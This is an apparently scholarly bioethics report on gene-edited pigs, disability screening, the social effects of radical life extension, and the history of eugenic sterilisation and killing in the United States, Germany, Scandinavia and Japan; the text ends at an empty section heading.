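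Even a short delay in closing intensive pig farms could cancel the benefit of the edit. Suppose that PRRS accounts for 5% of the suffering on these farms, and that they would otherwise close in 40 years. Eliminating the disease would then spare the pigs as much suffering as closing the farms two years early. Keeping the farms open for a little over two extra years would cancel that benefit. Two years is a short time in the life of an industry, so the edit could do net harm even if it had little political influence. If factory farming is not going to end anyway, there is nothing to delay, and the edit only reduces suffering. Devolder rightly considers the delay much less certain than the benefit to the pigs, but the delay could have the larger effect.

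She thinks adding up consequences is not enough, because people can also do wrong by taking part in a wrong, as a getaway driver does in a robbery. On the account of complicity she adopts, a person's share of the guilt depends on how bad the main wrong is, how much they contribute to it, and whether they share the wrongdoer's aims. Factory farming is a grave wrong in her view, but editing pigs to resist PRRS contributes only a little to it, since the farms would carry on regardless. An edit against a disease caused solely by mistreatment would contribute more, partly because it would signal that the mistreatment is acceptable. Adam Shriver, a vegan philosopher who supports editing farm animals to feel less pain, is less complicit than a scientist whom a meat company pays to make pigs grow faster.

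Intentions in the pig industry seem closer to the scientist's than to Shriver's. Peadar Lawlor of Teagasc, the Irish farm research agency, introduces the resistant pig as the next step after twenty years of rising productivity. Disease-resistant pigs suffer less, but farmers will buy them because PRRS is expensive.

Devolder proposes offsetting the complicity, for instance by combining the edit with a tax on factory-farmed meat or with support for lab-grown meat. This would work, but the companies that sell and buy the pigs have strong reasons to oppose the tax, and regulators approved the pigs without one. Still, the edit does not stop legislators from passing the tax separately.

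Research on public views does not yet show whether edited animals make people care less about farming conditions. The Pig Site's *The Green Light* reports that supporters of pork from PRRS-resistant pigs outnumber opponents twelve to one, but the article appears to be sponsored by PIC, and the ratio leaves out people who are undecided. Gesa Busch and colleagues surveyed people in five Western countries and found that they accept editing for disease resistance more readily in humans and plants than in farm animals, and that they accept editing least when the aim is more or better meat and milk. Neither survey measured whether approving of edited pigs makes people more likely to vote against larger pens.

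### Will support for disabled people shrink?

The loss-of-support argument holds that as genetic screening reduces the number of disabled people, those who remain will find it harder to get help, because public spending on care, schooling and research may fall, along with ordinary goodwill. Allen Buchanan, Dan Brock, Norman Daniels and Daniel Wikler discussed the argument in *From Chance to Choice* (2000).

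Fewer patients might mean less support for several reasons. A clinic that costs £1 million a year to run costs £1,000 for each of 1,000 patients, but £5,000 each if there are only 200. A smaller group also has fewer parents to campaign for it and offers drug companies a smaller market. Once parents can avoid having a disabled child, other people may also come to see the child as the parents' choice, blame them for it, and expect them to bear the expense.

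In 1995 Theresa Marteau and Harriet Drake asked doctors and members of the public in three European countries to judge imaginary mothers of children with Down syndrome. Participants blamed a mother more if she had declined a screening test than if nobody had offered her one. In *The Case against Perfection* (2007), the philosopher Michael Sandel raised a broader worry. He argued that people share their good fortune partly because they know that talent and health are a matter of luck, and that genetic choice would weaken this sense of a shared fate.

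Down syndrome is the best test of what happens to support for people with a condition, because prenatal screening for it has been common in rich countries for decades. Gert de Graaf and colleagues estimated that 417,000 people with Down syndrome were living in Europe in 2015, 27% fewer than the 572,000 there would have been without abortions after prenatal diagnosis. They estimated that the number in the United States rose from about 50,000 in 1950 to 206,000 in 2010, mainly because people with Down syndrome now live much longer. So screening can substantially reduce births while the number of people who need support keeps growing.

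Support for disabled people has grown as prenatal testing has spread. American law gave disabled children a right to public education in 1975 and banned much discrimination against disabled people in 1990. In 2018, seven years after a simple blood test for Down syndrome reached American clinics, the National Institutes of Health began a large new research programme on the condition. Denmark has offered screening to every pregnant woman since 2004, and only 18 children with Down syndrome were born there in 2019, but the country still has one of the most generous welfare states in the world. The loss-of-support argument could still be right, since support might have grown faster without screening, but these examples show that other forces, such as the disability rights movement, have so far been much stronger.

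In Cyprus, screening may even have helped existing patients. Thalassaemia, an inherited blood disease, was so common there in the 1970s that officials expected the cost of transfusions and drugs to overwhelm the health service. The government paired free treatment for living patients with screening for couples. Births of affected children fell almost to zero, which left more blood and money for each remaining patient. Cyprus is unusual because the disease took up so much of a small country's budget and the government promised both things together. Still, it suggests that a public commitment to existing patients can prevent the loss of support at a much lower cost than giving up screening.

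Defenders of screening can also point out that the argument applies to rubella vaccination, which prevents babies from being born deaf or blind, and to folic acid in flour, which prevents spina bifida. Both reduce the number of disabled people, and so in principle the support for the rest, but hardly anyone thinks that governments should withhold them for this reason. Critics may reply that a vaccine doesn't involve choosing which child to have. That difference matters to other objections to embryo selection, but not to this one, which is about the number of patients.

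The argument is stronger if only some parents stop having disabled children. Embryo screening requires IVF, which is expensive in many countries. If rich parents screened and poor parents didn't, some inherited conditions would gradually become concentrated among the poor, and families with money and connections, who are often the most effective campaigners, would have less reason to care about those conditions. This has not been shown to happen, and it would affect only a minority of disabled people, since most become disabled after birth through illness, accident or age.

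### Genes instead of schools and clean air

In 1991 the Canadian epidemiologist Abby Lippman used the word "geneticization" for the habit of explaining differences between people by their DNA. She feared that it would lead societies to look for the causes of illness inside individuals, when many of those causes lie in poverty and bad living conditions. Greenpeace makes a similar complaint about golden rice. Devolder quotes its view that the rice does not address poverty and poor diets, the main causes of vitamin A deficiency. The concern is that governments, research funders and employers might do less about such causes.

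At least one employer has tried something of this kind. In 2001 the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission sued the Burlington Northern Santa Fe railway for secretly testing the DNA of workers who had claimed that their jobs gave them carpal tunnel syndrome, a painful wrist condition. A genetic explanation could have helped the railway avoid blaming the work. The railway settled for $2.2 million the following year.

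Funding figures offer weaker support for the claim. Ronald Bayer and Sandro Galea reported in 2015 that the National Institutes of Health spent 50% more on research described with words such as "gene" or "genome" than on research described with "prevention". They also reported a steep fall in the share of projects with "public" or "population" in their titles. Both findings classify research by its wording, and a genetic study may aim at prevention. But money spent on one grant is not available for another, so displacement is plausible in research funding.

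There is less evidence that individuals relax their efforts. Gareth Hollands and colleagues reviewed 18 studies in 2016 and found that telling people their genetic risk of a disease had little or no effect on whether they smoked, ate better or exercised. Drugs may be different, because they offer actual protection. Takehiro Sugiyama and colleagues found that Americans taking statins, the most common cholesterol drugs, ate about 10% more calories in 2009–10 than statin users had ten years earlier, while other people's intake did not change. The statin users in the two periods were different people, so doctors may have begun prescribing statins to people who ate more.

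Genetic knowledge can also lead to social or environmental remedies. Hospitals test newborns for phenylketonuria, an inherited disorder that causes severe brain damage unless the child is given a special diet. In *The Genetic Lottery* (2021), the psychologist Kathryn Paige Harden argues that wealth should be shared more equally because genes are a form of luck, which nobody deserves. She adds that researchers can judge a school programme better if they allow for genetic differences between pupils. Sandel relies on the same idea of luck, but he worries about people who can choose genes, while Harden writes about people who understand the role of genes.

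Embryo selection for intelligence would be a poor substitute for schooling. In 2019 Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated that picking the embryo with the best genetic score would raise a child's IQ by about 2.5 points on average. The figure is probably higher now because the scores have improved. Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob (2018) found that each extra year of education raises IQ by between 1 and 5 points. Schools also reach nearly every child, whereas IVF accounts for fewer than one American birth in thirty. A government that cut school budgets even slightly because parents could select embryos would therefore lose more than it gained from selection. No government is known to have done so. A more likely danger is that wealthy parents who have paid for selection and then for private schools will see less reason to pay taxes for other people's children, but they could already withdraw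 from public schools without genetic technology.

In 2008, after the railway case, Congress prohibited employers from using genetic information in hiring, firing and promotion decisions and, in most cases, from asking for it. This removed much of the temptation to blame a worker's genes. Congress did not restrict genetic testing in general, so doctors could still use the tests.

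## Would much longer lives harm society?

Nobody has yet shown that any treatment slows ageing in people, so the harms that critics expect from much longer lives are all forecasts. Some can easily be checked with arithmetic, while others depend on guesses about how people would behave at 150.

### Ageing research in 2026

The best results still come from mice. Austad and colleagues report that rapamycin combined with acarbose, a diabetes drug, lengthened the median life of male mice by 29%, more than any other drug treatment in the standard testing programme. Most of the successful drugs work even when the mice are already middle-aged, so people might not have to start taking a human version in youth. But nine of the 14 successful drugs helped only males at the doses tested, and about 85% of the substances that enter the programme fail.

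Almost all human trials are small and test for safety or preliminary signs of benefit. The best-known plan for a large one, Targeting Aging with Metformin (TAME), would test whether a common diabetes drug delays the diseases of old age. It would cost about $50 million, which its supporters have not managed to raise in nearly a decade of trying. Research on rapamycin is further along in pet dogs than in people, and a trial now under way in dogs could detect a 9% change in lifespan.

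Another line of research tries to make old cells young again. Shinya Yamanaka shared a Nobel Prize in 2012 for showing that four genes can turn an adult cell back into something like an embryonic one. A full reset can cause tumours, so the American company Life Biosciences leaves out the gene most closely linked to cancer and tries to take cells back only to the point before they stopped working. Doctors inject the other three genes into the eye, and a daily antibiotic switches them on for eight weeks. *World-first* (Ledford, 2026) reported the first treatment of a person in June. In October the company said that two of its first three patients, who have glaucoma, showed early signs of better vision, and that none had serious side effects. A safety committee has allowed it to triple the dose, according to the Chinese news report *全球首个细胞“返老还童”人体试验取得阶段性成功* (红星新闻, 2026). Results from three patients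 without a comparison group are weak evidence, especially because people often do better on visual field tests with practice. Even a clear success would show only that the treatment restores some sight.

Curing diseases one at a time would not produce radical life extension. The President's Council on Bioethics, in *Beyond Therapy* (2003), estimated that eliminating diabetes, cancer and all cardiovascular disease would raise American life expectancy from 78 to about 90. A drug that did for people what rapamycin does for mice would raise it to nearly 100. Critics of life extension mostly discuss lives of 150 years or more, and no drug has come close to doubling the life of a mouse. The critics answer that modest success would lead to more. Aubrey de Grey, an opponent of these critics, agreed with them on this point in *Escape Velocity* (2004), disputing some scientists' reassurances to the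 public that a gain of about 30% was the most anyone could achieve.

### Who would get the drug, and when?

Rich people would probably get a life-extending drug first. Raj Chetty and colleagues found in 2016 that the richest 1% of American men already lived almost 15 years longer than the poorest 1%, and an expensive drug would widen this gap. The usual reply is that withholding the drug would be "levelling down", making people equal by taking from the better-off without giving anything to the worse-off. In 2004 the philosopher John Davis compared such a policy to suttee, the former Indian custom in which a widow burned to death on her husband's funeral pyre.

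The reply is sound if the rich pay for the drug themselves and the poor lose nothing. It is weaker if a public health service buys the drug for people who already live longest, because the money could have treated someone else. It also doesn't address Michael Blake's argument that the rich would come to see the poor as a different sort of creature. If he is right, the poor lose something when the rich live to 160, even if they lose no money.

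How long the gap would last depends on the kind of treatment. Pills usually become cheap once their patents expire. American regulators have found that prices fall by more than 95% when at least six generic versions compete. A year of HIV drugs cost over $10,000 in 2000 and now costs under $100 in many poor countries, though that took years of campaigning, and millions of people died in the meantime. Metformin already costs little more than aspirin, which helps to explain why TAME has no funder, since no company could earn back the cost of the trial. Gene therapies have a worse record on price, with several costing more than $2 million per patient, and an injection like the one for glaucoma would also need a specialist to give it.

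Low prices don't guarantee wide use, either. Drugs for high blood pressure cost a few cents a day, yet only about one in five people with the condition has it under control. Governments would have reason to distribute a pill that worked, because healthy old people can keep working and need less care. Austad and colleagues cite an estimate that slowing ageing modestly would bring Americans health benefits worth $7.1 trillion over 50 years. But pension spending would rise unless people retired later, and voters have often resisted later retirement. If the treatment is a pill, it would probably reach most people in rich countries within about two decades of its launch and the poorest countries much later.

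### Would the world become too crowded?

The philosopher Peter Singer thought that life extension would soon produce more people than the world can support. Davis reports in ORBITER's *The Ethical Conundrum of Life Extension* that two-thirds of people in a Pew survey shared his worry. A simple calculation shows when this worry is justified.

Suppose that nobody ever dies and that each generation is a fixed share R of the one before. If the first generation has one million people, the next has R million, the one after that R² million, and so on. Call the eventual total S million. Everyone after the first generation forms a copy of the whole series, scaled down by R, so S = 1 + RS, which gives

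S = 1/(1 − R)

as long as R is below 1. Since each couple must replace two people, R is half the number of children per woman. The totals below are multiples of the first generation.

| Children per woman | R | Total after five generations | Eventual total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.94 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 3.05 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | No limit, with one full generation added each time |
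| 3 | 1.5 | 13.2 | No limit, with each addition larger than the last |

Even if people stopped dying, a population with fewer than two children per woman would stop growing, whereas one with three children per woman grows without end even at ordinary lifespans. In *Overcoming Population Arguments to Living Longer*, Max More cites the demographer S. Jay Olshansky's calculation that if Americans had stopped dying in 2002, their population would still have grown more slowly than it did in the baby boom after the Second World War.

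More concludes that lifespan hardly matters in the long run. That is true of the population's growth rate, but lifespan does affect its size, which crowding depends on. If births stay constant, the population eventually equals yearly births times the average lifespan, so doubling the lifespan doubles the population.

Davis and the demographer Shahin Davoudpour made projections for lives of 150 years. At half a child per woman, the population rises by a third and later declines. At 1.5 children, roughly the European figure, a billion people become three billion in 125 years. The population would then shrink, not stay at three billion indefinitely as Davis says, because once the first generation reaches 150, each generation that dies is larger than the one being born. Their revised model in *Life Extension and Overpopulation* adds deaths from causes other than ageing. They find that lives of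 120 years would not increase the population much at the fertility rates of rich countries, but lives of 1,000 years could overcrowd the world even at very low fertility.

Leonid Gavrilov and Natalia Gavrilova reached a milder result for Sweden, which had nine million people in 2005. They projected that, without migration or new treatments, its population would fall by about a third by 2105. If people stopped ageing at 60, half of the men would live past 134 and half of the women past 180, but the population would grow by only 22% over the century. Growth would also be 22% if people instead grew younger from 60 until their risk of dying fell to that of a 10-year-old, and 47% if they began growing younger at 40. If only a tenth of Swedes accepted the treatment, the population would shrink by 28%. In *An Interview With Leonid Gavrilov And Natalia Gavrilova*, the two demographers explain that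 growth has a ceiling when women have fewer than two children each, which also follows from the formula.

Their increase is much smaller than those in the table because Sweden's nine million already included several generations, and because people who stop ageing at 60 still die at the rate of 60-year-olds. The projection also covers only a century, which is shorter than one of these lifetimes, so it misses the full effect. It does show that crowding would come slowly, leaving governments decades to respond.

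In many countries, longer lives would at first only slow population decline. *Investments in health and mortality reduction to address population decline* compares how much a country's 2050 population would rise if death rates fell to Japan's level or if births rose immediately to the replacement rate. Lower death rates would add more people in at least 28 countries and territories. Bulgaria, for example, had 6.9 million people in 2021 and is projected to have 5.5 million in 2050. It would have 6.3 million with Japanese death rates and 5.9 million with replacement fertility. An old person who survives adds as much to the population as a new baby does, but the baby may later have children.

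### Choosing between long life and children

Davis proposes a policy he calls Forced Choice. Anyone may take the life-extending treatment, but those who do must accept a limit on how many children they have. If nobody died, keeping the population within T times the size of its first generation would require women to have an average of at most 2(1 − 1/T) children. That is half a child per woman if the population may grow by a third, and one child if it may double.

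Davis justifies the policy by John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which lets the state restrict people's liberty to stop them from harming others. Crowding would harm people who never took the treatment. He adds that users will have consented to the limit, because they could have kept a normal lifespan. A user might object that having to choose is itself a harm. Davis answers that if failing to get what you want counts as harm, a law against drunk driving harms the drunk driver. This is a good answer. His suggestion that a right to life may cover only a normal span is weaker, because few people think that an 85-year-old loses the right to a pacemaker just because most people die before 85.

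The harder problem is enforcement. Fining couples on the treatment who have a forbidden child would let the rich buy extra children, and withdrawing the drug could kill the parents. Davoudpour and Davis reject the objection that radical life extension would be wrong because society would probably fail to impose any limit. Hong Kong offers some support for their optimism. Women there have about 0.75 children each without any law requiring it, and at that rate the population would peak at 1.6 times the first generation even if nobody died. But women might have more children if they could wait until 90, so today's low rates may not last.

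*Self‐Giving and Reflections on Life Extension* suggests that refusing life-extending treatment could be an act of love, because it avoids the risk that the state will restrict births. But one person's refusal would make almost no difference to that risk, so the argument works as an account of good character rather than as a population policy.

### Fewer newcomers

A society can avoid crowding by having fewer children, but then it has few young people. Under the strictest version of Forced Choice, with half a child per woman and no deaths, the newest generation would make up only 0.3% of the population after a century. Even without any limit on births, longer lives reduce the share of young people. In a stable population, about 38% of people are under 30 if everyone lives to 80, 19% if everyone lives to 160, and 3% if everyone lives to 1,000.

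The philosopher Christopher Gyngell, who also examined precaution in embryo editing, thinks the most serious objection to very long lives is that they could delay the correction of moral mistakes. With a co-author in The Conversation, he argues that people interpret new evidence as confirming what they already believe, even when their minds are sharp. If people lived that long, some who formed their moral views a century earlier would still hold power. Past societies accepted slavery and made homosexuality a crime, and ours has probably made mistakes that we can't see. Slower generational turnover could also leave humanity less able to adapt to a threat of extinction.

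The best evidence comes from science. Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin studied 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active, and compared their fields with similar fields whose stars were still alive. After the stars died, their collaborators published less in these fields and outsiders published about 8% more. The outsiders' papers drew on different earlier work and were unusually likely to become highly cited. The economists found little sign that the stars had blocked rivals by controlling grants or journals. Outsiders seem mostly to have been reluctant to challenge the stars.

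The study supports Gyngell, but the effect is modest, and there are ways to produce it without a death. Star scientists could retire, change subjects or hand over their laboratories, and funders could reserve money for newcomers. Long careers also have benefits. The economist Benjamin Jones found that over the twentieth century, scientists and inventors began their important work at later ages, probably because they had more to learn first. Someone who trains until 35 and stays sharp until 130 would have 95 years to use that training.

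The evidence about moral views is mixed. Dawn Baunach found that American support for same-sex marriage rose between 1988 and 2010 mostly because people changed their minds, and less because older people died. Kevin Kiley and Stephen Vaisey found in 2020 that on most other survey questions, adults' answers vary around a settled view and rarely change for good. If that is typical, much social change depends on younger people replacing older ones. Nobody knows whether this resistance to change comes from an ageing brain, which a treatment might rejuvenate, or from having held an opinion for a long time, in which case longer lives would make it worse.

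### Rulers who do not die

On 3 September 2025, a microphone at a military parade in Beijing picked up Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping, both 72, discussing organ transplants. Putin's interpreter said that repeated transplants might let people grow younger and even become immortal. Xi answered that, by some predictions, people might live to 150 this century. Both men had already changed their countries' rules so they could stay in office longer, and their conversation revived the fear of a dictator who never dies. The biologist David Gems had raised it more than twenty years earlier. He thought life extension would benefit individuals but considered the likely concentration of power a decisive reason not to develop it, according to *Life in Over-abundance* (Bhattacharya and Simpson, 2014).

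Anders Sandberg, a futurist who worked for many years at Oxford, has replied with data on how long dictators last. Most lose power for reasons other than old age, so a cure for ageing would not greatly lengthen the average reign. Research on authoritarian politics supports this. Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders removed by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders overthrew about two-thirds of them in coups, and popular uprisings removed 11%. Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz found that 79 dictators died in office between 1946 and 2014 and that the regime survived in 92% of the cases, which suggests that waiting for a dictator to die is a poor way to end a dictatorship.

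The main worry, however, is rulers who become much safer than average by destroying their rivals. If rivals have an 8% chance of removing a ruler each year, he has about a 1.5% chance of lasting 50 years. If he cuts that yearly risk to 2%, he has a 36% chance of lasting another 50 years and a 13% chance of lasting another century. Ageing now limits such reigns, and a cure would remove that limit.

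Regime survival also understates how much a ruler's death can change. The Soviet Communist Party outlived Stalin, but within weeks of his death in 1953 the new leaders began releasing prisoners from the camps. China's party outlived Mao and soon opened the economy. Spain held free elections less than two years after Franco died. Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken studied rulers who died in office of natural causes or accidents, and found that these deaths changed economic growth, mainly in autocracies. Growth sometimes worsened, so a long-lived ruler could occasionally be good for a country.

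Sandberg's reply therefore works better against the claim that dictatorship would become normal than against the claim that one or two rulers might keep power for centuries. Term limits would help in democracies, but the dangerous rulers are those who can abolish them. Still, withholding the treatment from everyone would do great harm. Ageing causes roughly two-thirds of the world's 60 million or so deaths a year, and only someone who thinks the danger is very high could justify letting all those people die so that a few tyrants die too. Gems seems to have become more sympathetic to the treatment. In *Tragedy and delight* (2011), he describes slowed ageing as a dilemma, because it could relieve suffering on a scale comparable to antibiotics but might also bring lifespans that many people find unnerving.

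### The case for a limited life

Leon Kass, who chaired the President's Council, would object to very long lives even if they caused neither tyranny nor overcrowding. *Should we treat aging as a disease?* quotes his appeal to resist the "siren song of the conquest of aging and death". In *L'Chaim and Its Limits* (2001), Kass argues that people take life seriously because it is short. A limit makes them choose what to do, finish it, and love people and things that will not last. He also thinks that people who want more years really long for something complete and lasting, which extra time cannot supply. In his view, the best response to mortality is to have children and prepare them to take over, and someone who wants to stay young forever is refusing to make way for them.

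The Council's report applies this to society. It calls the wish for an ageless body ordinary, something everybody feels when a parent grows frail. But it argues that no lifespan would satisfy this wish, so trying to slow ageing is hard to tell apart from trying to live forever. It also argues that families and workplaces depend on each generation giving way to the next. If people stayed vigorous for decades longer, their children might wait most of their lives to take on responsibility. The report doesn't claim these losses are certain, but it asks people to consider them before science makes the choice seem inevitable.

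Daniel Callahan, a co-founder of the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute in New York, reached a similar view by asking what medicine is for. In *Setting Limits* (1987), he defined a natural lifespan as one in which a person has largely had the chance to work, love and raise a family. He thought it ended in a person's late seventies or early eighties, when death is sad but acceptable. After that, he argued, publicly funded medicine should relieve suffering and stop trying to prolong life, and the old should use their time to serve the young. He also said that he knew of no social good that would come from conquering death, and that individual choice was the wrong way to settle a matter that would change everybody's lives.

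*Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five* misses Callahan's point when it makes the common argument that a lifespan of 78 cannot be natural because the American average was 40 in 1860 and 54 in 1915. Those averages were low mainly because so many children died, and people who survived childhood often reached 70. A better reply starts from Callahan's own reason for accepting death at 80, which is that most people have by then done what they are able to do. If a woman of 80 could start a second career or a second family, that reason would no longer apply, and he would need another one for accepting death at that age.

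Kass's argument is harder to refute, because it partly describes how a good life feels. But people already differ greatly in how long they expect to live, and those who expect 90 years do not seem less serious than those who expect 60. People who didn't age could still die in accidents, so they could still be brave. The Council is right about the missing limit, but the same is true of road safety, and nobody thinks that is a reason to stop improving it. Kass and the Council have a stronger argument about the generations, which is close to Gyngell's.

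### More lives or longer ones?

In 1991 Singer objected to life extension on the basis of population ethics, the part of philosophy that asks how many people should live and how well. He imagined a drug that doubles the lifespan, with births halved to keep the population constant. If people are somewhat less fresh and happy in their added years, total happiness falls. For example, if ten billion people are alive at any time, each with a welfare of 1, and the drug means that half of them are in their added years with a welfare of 0.9, the total drops from 10 billion to 9.5 billion. Singer concluded that scientists should not develop the drug. His conclusion depends on the added years being worse, which is doubtful, since many surveys find that people in their seventies are at least as satisfied as those in middle age.

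Gregory Lewis's *How much life does a man need?* relies on a weaker assumption. He argues that the universe can support only a finite amount of life, so longer lives must eventually leave room for fewer people. He also adopts prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who has less. The value of a world is then G(f₁) + G(f₂) + … + G(fₙ), where fᵢ is person i's lifetime welfare and G rises more slowly as welfare increases. If G is the square root and each year of life adds one unit of welfare, one life of 700 years has a value of √700, about 26, while ten lives of 70 years have a total value of 10 × √70, about 84.

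Lewis also imagines an existence lottery in which ten possible people must agree on a rule before they know which of them will exist. They can give one person 700 years and the others nothing, or give each person 70 years. Lewis expects them to choose 70 years each, and he thinks a person who takes the longer life has taken it from the other nine.

The obvious objection is that 700 lives of one year would score higher still. Lewis calls this Logan's sprint, after the film Logan's Run, in which people must die at 30. He answers that childhood is largely an investment in adult life, so very short lives waste it. That seems right, but he then needs an ideal length, which he puts at about 50 or 60 years, less than most people in rich countries now live. He even suggests that governments might spend health money on encouraging smoking, drinking and fatty food. Most readers will take this as a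 sign of a mistake earlier in the argument.

One premise that may be mistaken is that people who never exist have a claim on the living. Many philosophers hold that we should make existing people better off but have no comparable duty to create new ones, and on that view life extension looks very good. Lewis objects with a puzzle about three possible worlds. In the first, Ann has a welfare of 2 and Ben has 1. In the second, Ben has 2 and Cal has 1. In the third, Cal has 2 and Ann has 1. Any two of these worlds have only one person in common. If only that person's welfare counts, the second world is better than the first, the third is better than the second, and the first is better than the third, so no world is best. This is a difficulty for his opponents, but Lewis admits that his own side has to accept that an enormous population with lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller,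 very happy one.

Lewis's objection has little force at present, because longer lives prevent new ones only if there is no room for both. Having living grandparents doesn't lead couples in Sweden to have fewer children, and as long as couples go on having the same number, life extension adds years without preventing any births. The objection would apply in a world with no room for more people, or under Davis's Forced Choice, which avoids crowding by preventing births.

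Public opinion seems to fall between the two sides. In *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics*, Julian Savulescu describes an unpublished survey of 198 British people. Asked to choose between two million people living 100 years and 64 million living 75 years, 69% preferred the smaller population, although the larger one would have 24 times as many years of life. The preference weakened at about 150 years, and only 52% chose two million people living 200 years over the alternative. The survey is small, and people are bad at imagining millions. But it suggests that most people want longer lives than people have now and see less value in lives much beyond 150 years.

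### Do promised cures weaken prevention?

Few of the leading critics of life extension argue that the promise of a cure will make people neglect their health. The nearest common complaint is about money and attention. In 2015 Bill Gates called it egocentric for rich people to fund research into living longer while malaria and tuberculosis remained. This objection to how people spend money is a claim about mitigation deterrence only if the spending replaces other work. Sam Altman's $180 million investment in Retro Biosciences, which aims to add ten healthy years to human life, was private money that might otherwise have gone into another technology company.

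Psychologists have tested something similar with vitamins. In 2011, Wen-Bin Chiou and colleagues gave people dummy pills and told some of them they were vitamin supplements. Those people felt less vulnerable, showed less interest in exercise and walked less than people who knew the pills did nothing. Smokers who thought they had taken vitamin C smoked more. These experiments were small and measured behaviour over a few hours at most, so they are weak evidence about years of habit. They also concern a product that people believed they had already taken, and there seems to be no good study of whether news about anti-ageing research makes people less careful.

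In *Humanity's End* (2010), the philosopher Nicholas Agar argues that people who no longer aged would become terrified of accidents, because they would lose centuries of life in a fatal crash instead of decades. He predicts that they would stop driving to the cinema, give up swimming in the sea and retreat into virtual worlds. Bhattacharya and Simpson reply that people do not weigh risks in this calculating way.

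Someone who weighed every risk accurately might still drive to the cinema, even with centuries left to live. American roads have about 1.2 deaths for every 100 million miles driven. A ten-mile trip therefore shortens expected life by about two and a half minutes for someone with 40 years left, and by about 50 minutes for someone with 800 years left. Many people would accept that for a good film, though they would have a strong reason to want safer roads. If a drug slowed ageing but did not prevent lung cancer, each cigarette would also put more years at risk than it does now. People who understood this would have more reason to quit, while those who believed the drug protected them generally might smoke more, as in Chiou's experiments.

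## What was done in the name of eugenics, and what made it wrong?

Critics of embryo selection, unlike critics of life extension, can point to things that governments have already done. During the twentieth century, states sterilised more than half a million people to try to improve the heredity of their populations, and Nazi Germany went on to murder disabled people in hospitals and asylums. People still disagree about why this was wrong, and their answers affect which modern practices alarm them.

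### Galton and the American laws

The English scientist Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" in 1883. He used it for both a science of human improvement and a movement to put that science into practice (Wilson 2017, *Eugenics and Philosophy*). Galton mainly wanted gifted people to have more children, and he proposed dowries for talented young women and cheap houses for "exceptionally promising young couples" (Paul 2001, *Genetic Engineering and Eugenics*). Encouraging such births became known as positive eugenics, while negative eugenics meant stopping people with supposedly bad heredity from having children.

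His follower Karl Pearson taught that "nature dominates nurture" and that all human qualities are inherited to about the same degree, according to a 1909 article, *The Groundwork of Eugenics*. If he was right, better schools and housing would not improve the heredity of later generations.

Indiana passed the first eugenic sterilisation law in 1907, and 31 other American states had followed by 1937. The historian Alexandra Minna Stern (2021) puts the number of people sterilised at about 60,000, while Teaching American History's *Buck v. Bell* (1927) says almost 70,000. About 20,000 of them were in California, according to Smithsonian Magazine. Researchers who studied the Californian records found that Latina women in the institutions were 59% more likely to be sterilised than other women.

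The Supreme Court upheld such laws in 1927. Virginia wanted to sterilise Carrie Buck, a young woman in its Colony for Epileptics and Feeble-Minded, where her mother also lived. Encyclopedia Virginia's *Buck v. Bell* (1927) reproduces the opinion, which Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote for eight of the nine judges. Holmes praised the law's safeguards, which included a hearing, a guardian, a written record and two appeals. He reasoned that a state which asks its best citizens to die in war can ask a lesser sacrifice of people who "sap the strength of the State". He also thought the principle behind compulsory vaccination covered "cutting the Fallopian tubes", and concluded that "three generations of imbeciles are enough."

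In practice, the safeguards did not protect Buck. Her lawyer called no witnesses for her, and the historian Paul Lombardo found that he had been a director of the Colony and was a friend of the opposing lawyer. Her daughter Vivian, the third supposed imbecile, later made her school's honour roll. The vaccination case that Holmes cited had upheld a five-dollar fine for refusing the vaccine. The Court has never overruled *Buck v. Bell* (Lazarus 2026).

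### Germany, Scandinavia and Japan

In July 1933, six months after Hitler took power, Germany passed its Law for the Prevention of Offspring with Hereditary Diseases. It drew on the laws of Indiana and California, according to The Conversation's *Forced sterilization policies in the US targeted minorities and those with disabilities*, and doctors sterilised about 400,000 people under it. Most of the victims were non-Jewish Germans with diagnoses such as feeble-mindedness or schizophrenia, though the article describes them as mostly Jews and other "undesirables". Courts of two doctors and a judge decided the cases. Thousands of people, mostly women, died from the operation.

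The killing began in 1939, first of disabled children and then of adults. Hitler signed a secret authorisation, backdated to the first day of the war, but never passed a law for it. By August 1941, staff at six institutions had gassed about 70,000 patients. Hitler then stopped the gassing, after a Catholic bishop denounced the murders from the pulpit, but doctors and nurses went on killing with drugs and starvation. Historians put the total at 200,000 or more deaths. Some of the staff later ran death camps in occupied Poland.

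The killing did not obviously serve a eugenic purpose, since most of the victims were locked up and many were already sterile. The organisers asked whether a patient could work, and afterwards calculated how much food and money the murders had saved. But eugenicists had spent decades describing such patients as a burden and a danger to the nation, which made it easier for doctors to see their deaths as a benefit.

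Democracies with generous welfare states also sterilised people. Denmark passed Europe's first national sterilisation law in 1929, and Sweden passed one in 1934. Swedish doctors had sterilised about 63,000 people by 1975, more than 90% of them women. Many asked for the operation, but officials often made it a condition of getting an abortion or leaving an institution. A government inquiry in 2000 estimated that about 27,000 people had been forced or pressured into it.

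Japan passed its Eugenic Protection Law in 1948, after the Nazi crimes were known, and kept it until 1996. The law aimed to prevent the birth of "inferior descendants", and doctors sterilised about 25,000 people under it, according to the Supreme Court of Japan's *Case seeking state redress* (2024). In 1953 the health ministry told prefectures that they could use restraint, anaesthetics or deception where this was unavoidable. About 16,500 of the operations were done without consent, according to FLAC, an Irish legal-aid organisation. Consent in the other cases was not always real. In 1960 a pregnant deaf woman's mother took her to hospital, where doctors aborted the pregnancy and sterilised her, counting the mother's agreement as the couple's.

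In July 2024 the court ruled that the law had been unconstitutional from the start and refused to let the government use a 20-year time limit to avoid paying damages. Parliament then set compensation at 15 million yen for each person sterilised. By the end of September 2026 the government had approved 933 such claims, under 4% of the estimated number of victims, according to 春夏冬 (2026), *旧優生保護法の補償審査、第20回部会で49件中23件を認定 本人の補償金は8件 9月末の累計認定は2061件*. Many victims have died, and in many cases no record of the operation survives.

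### Supporters on the left and the right

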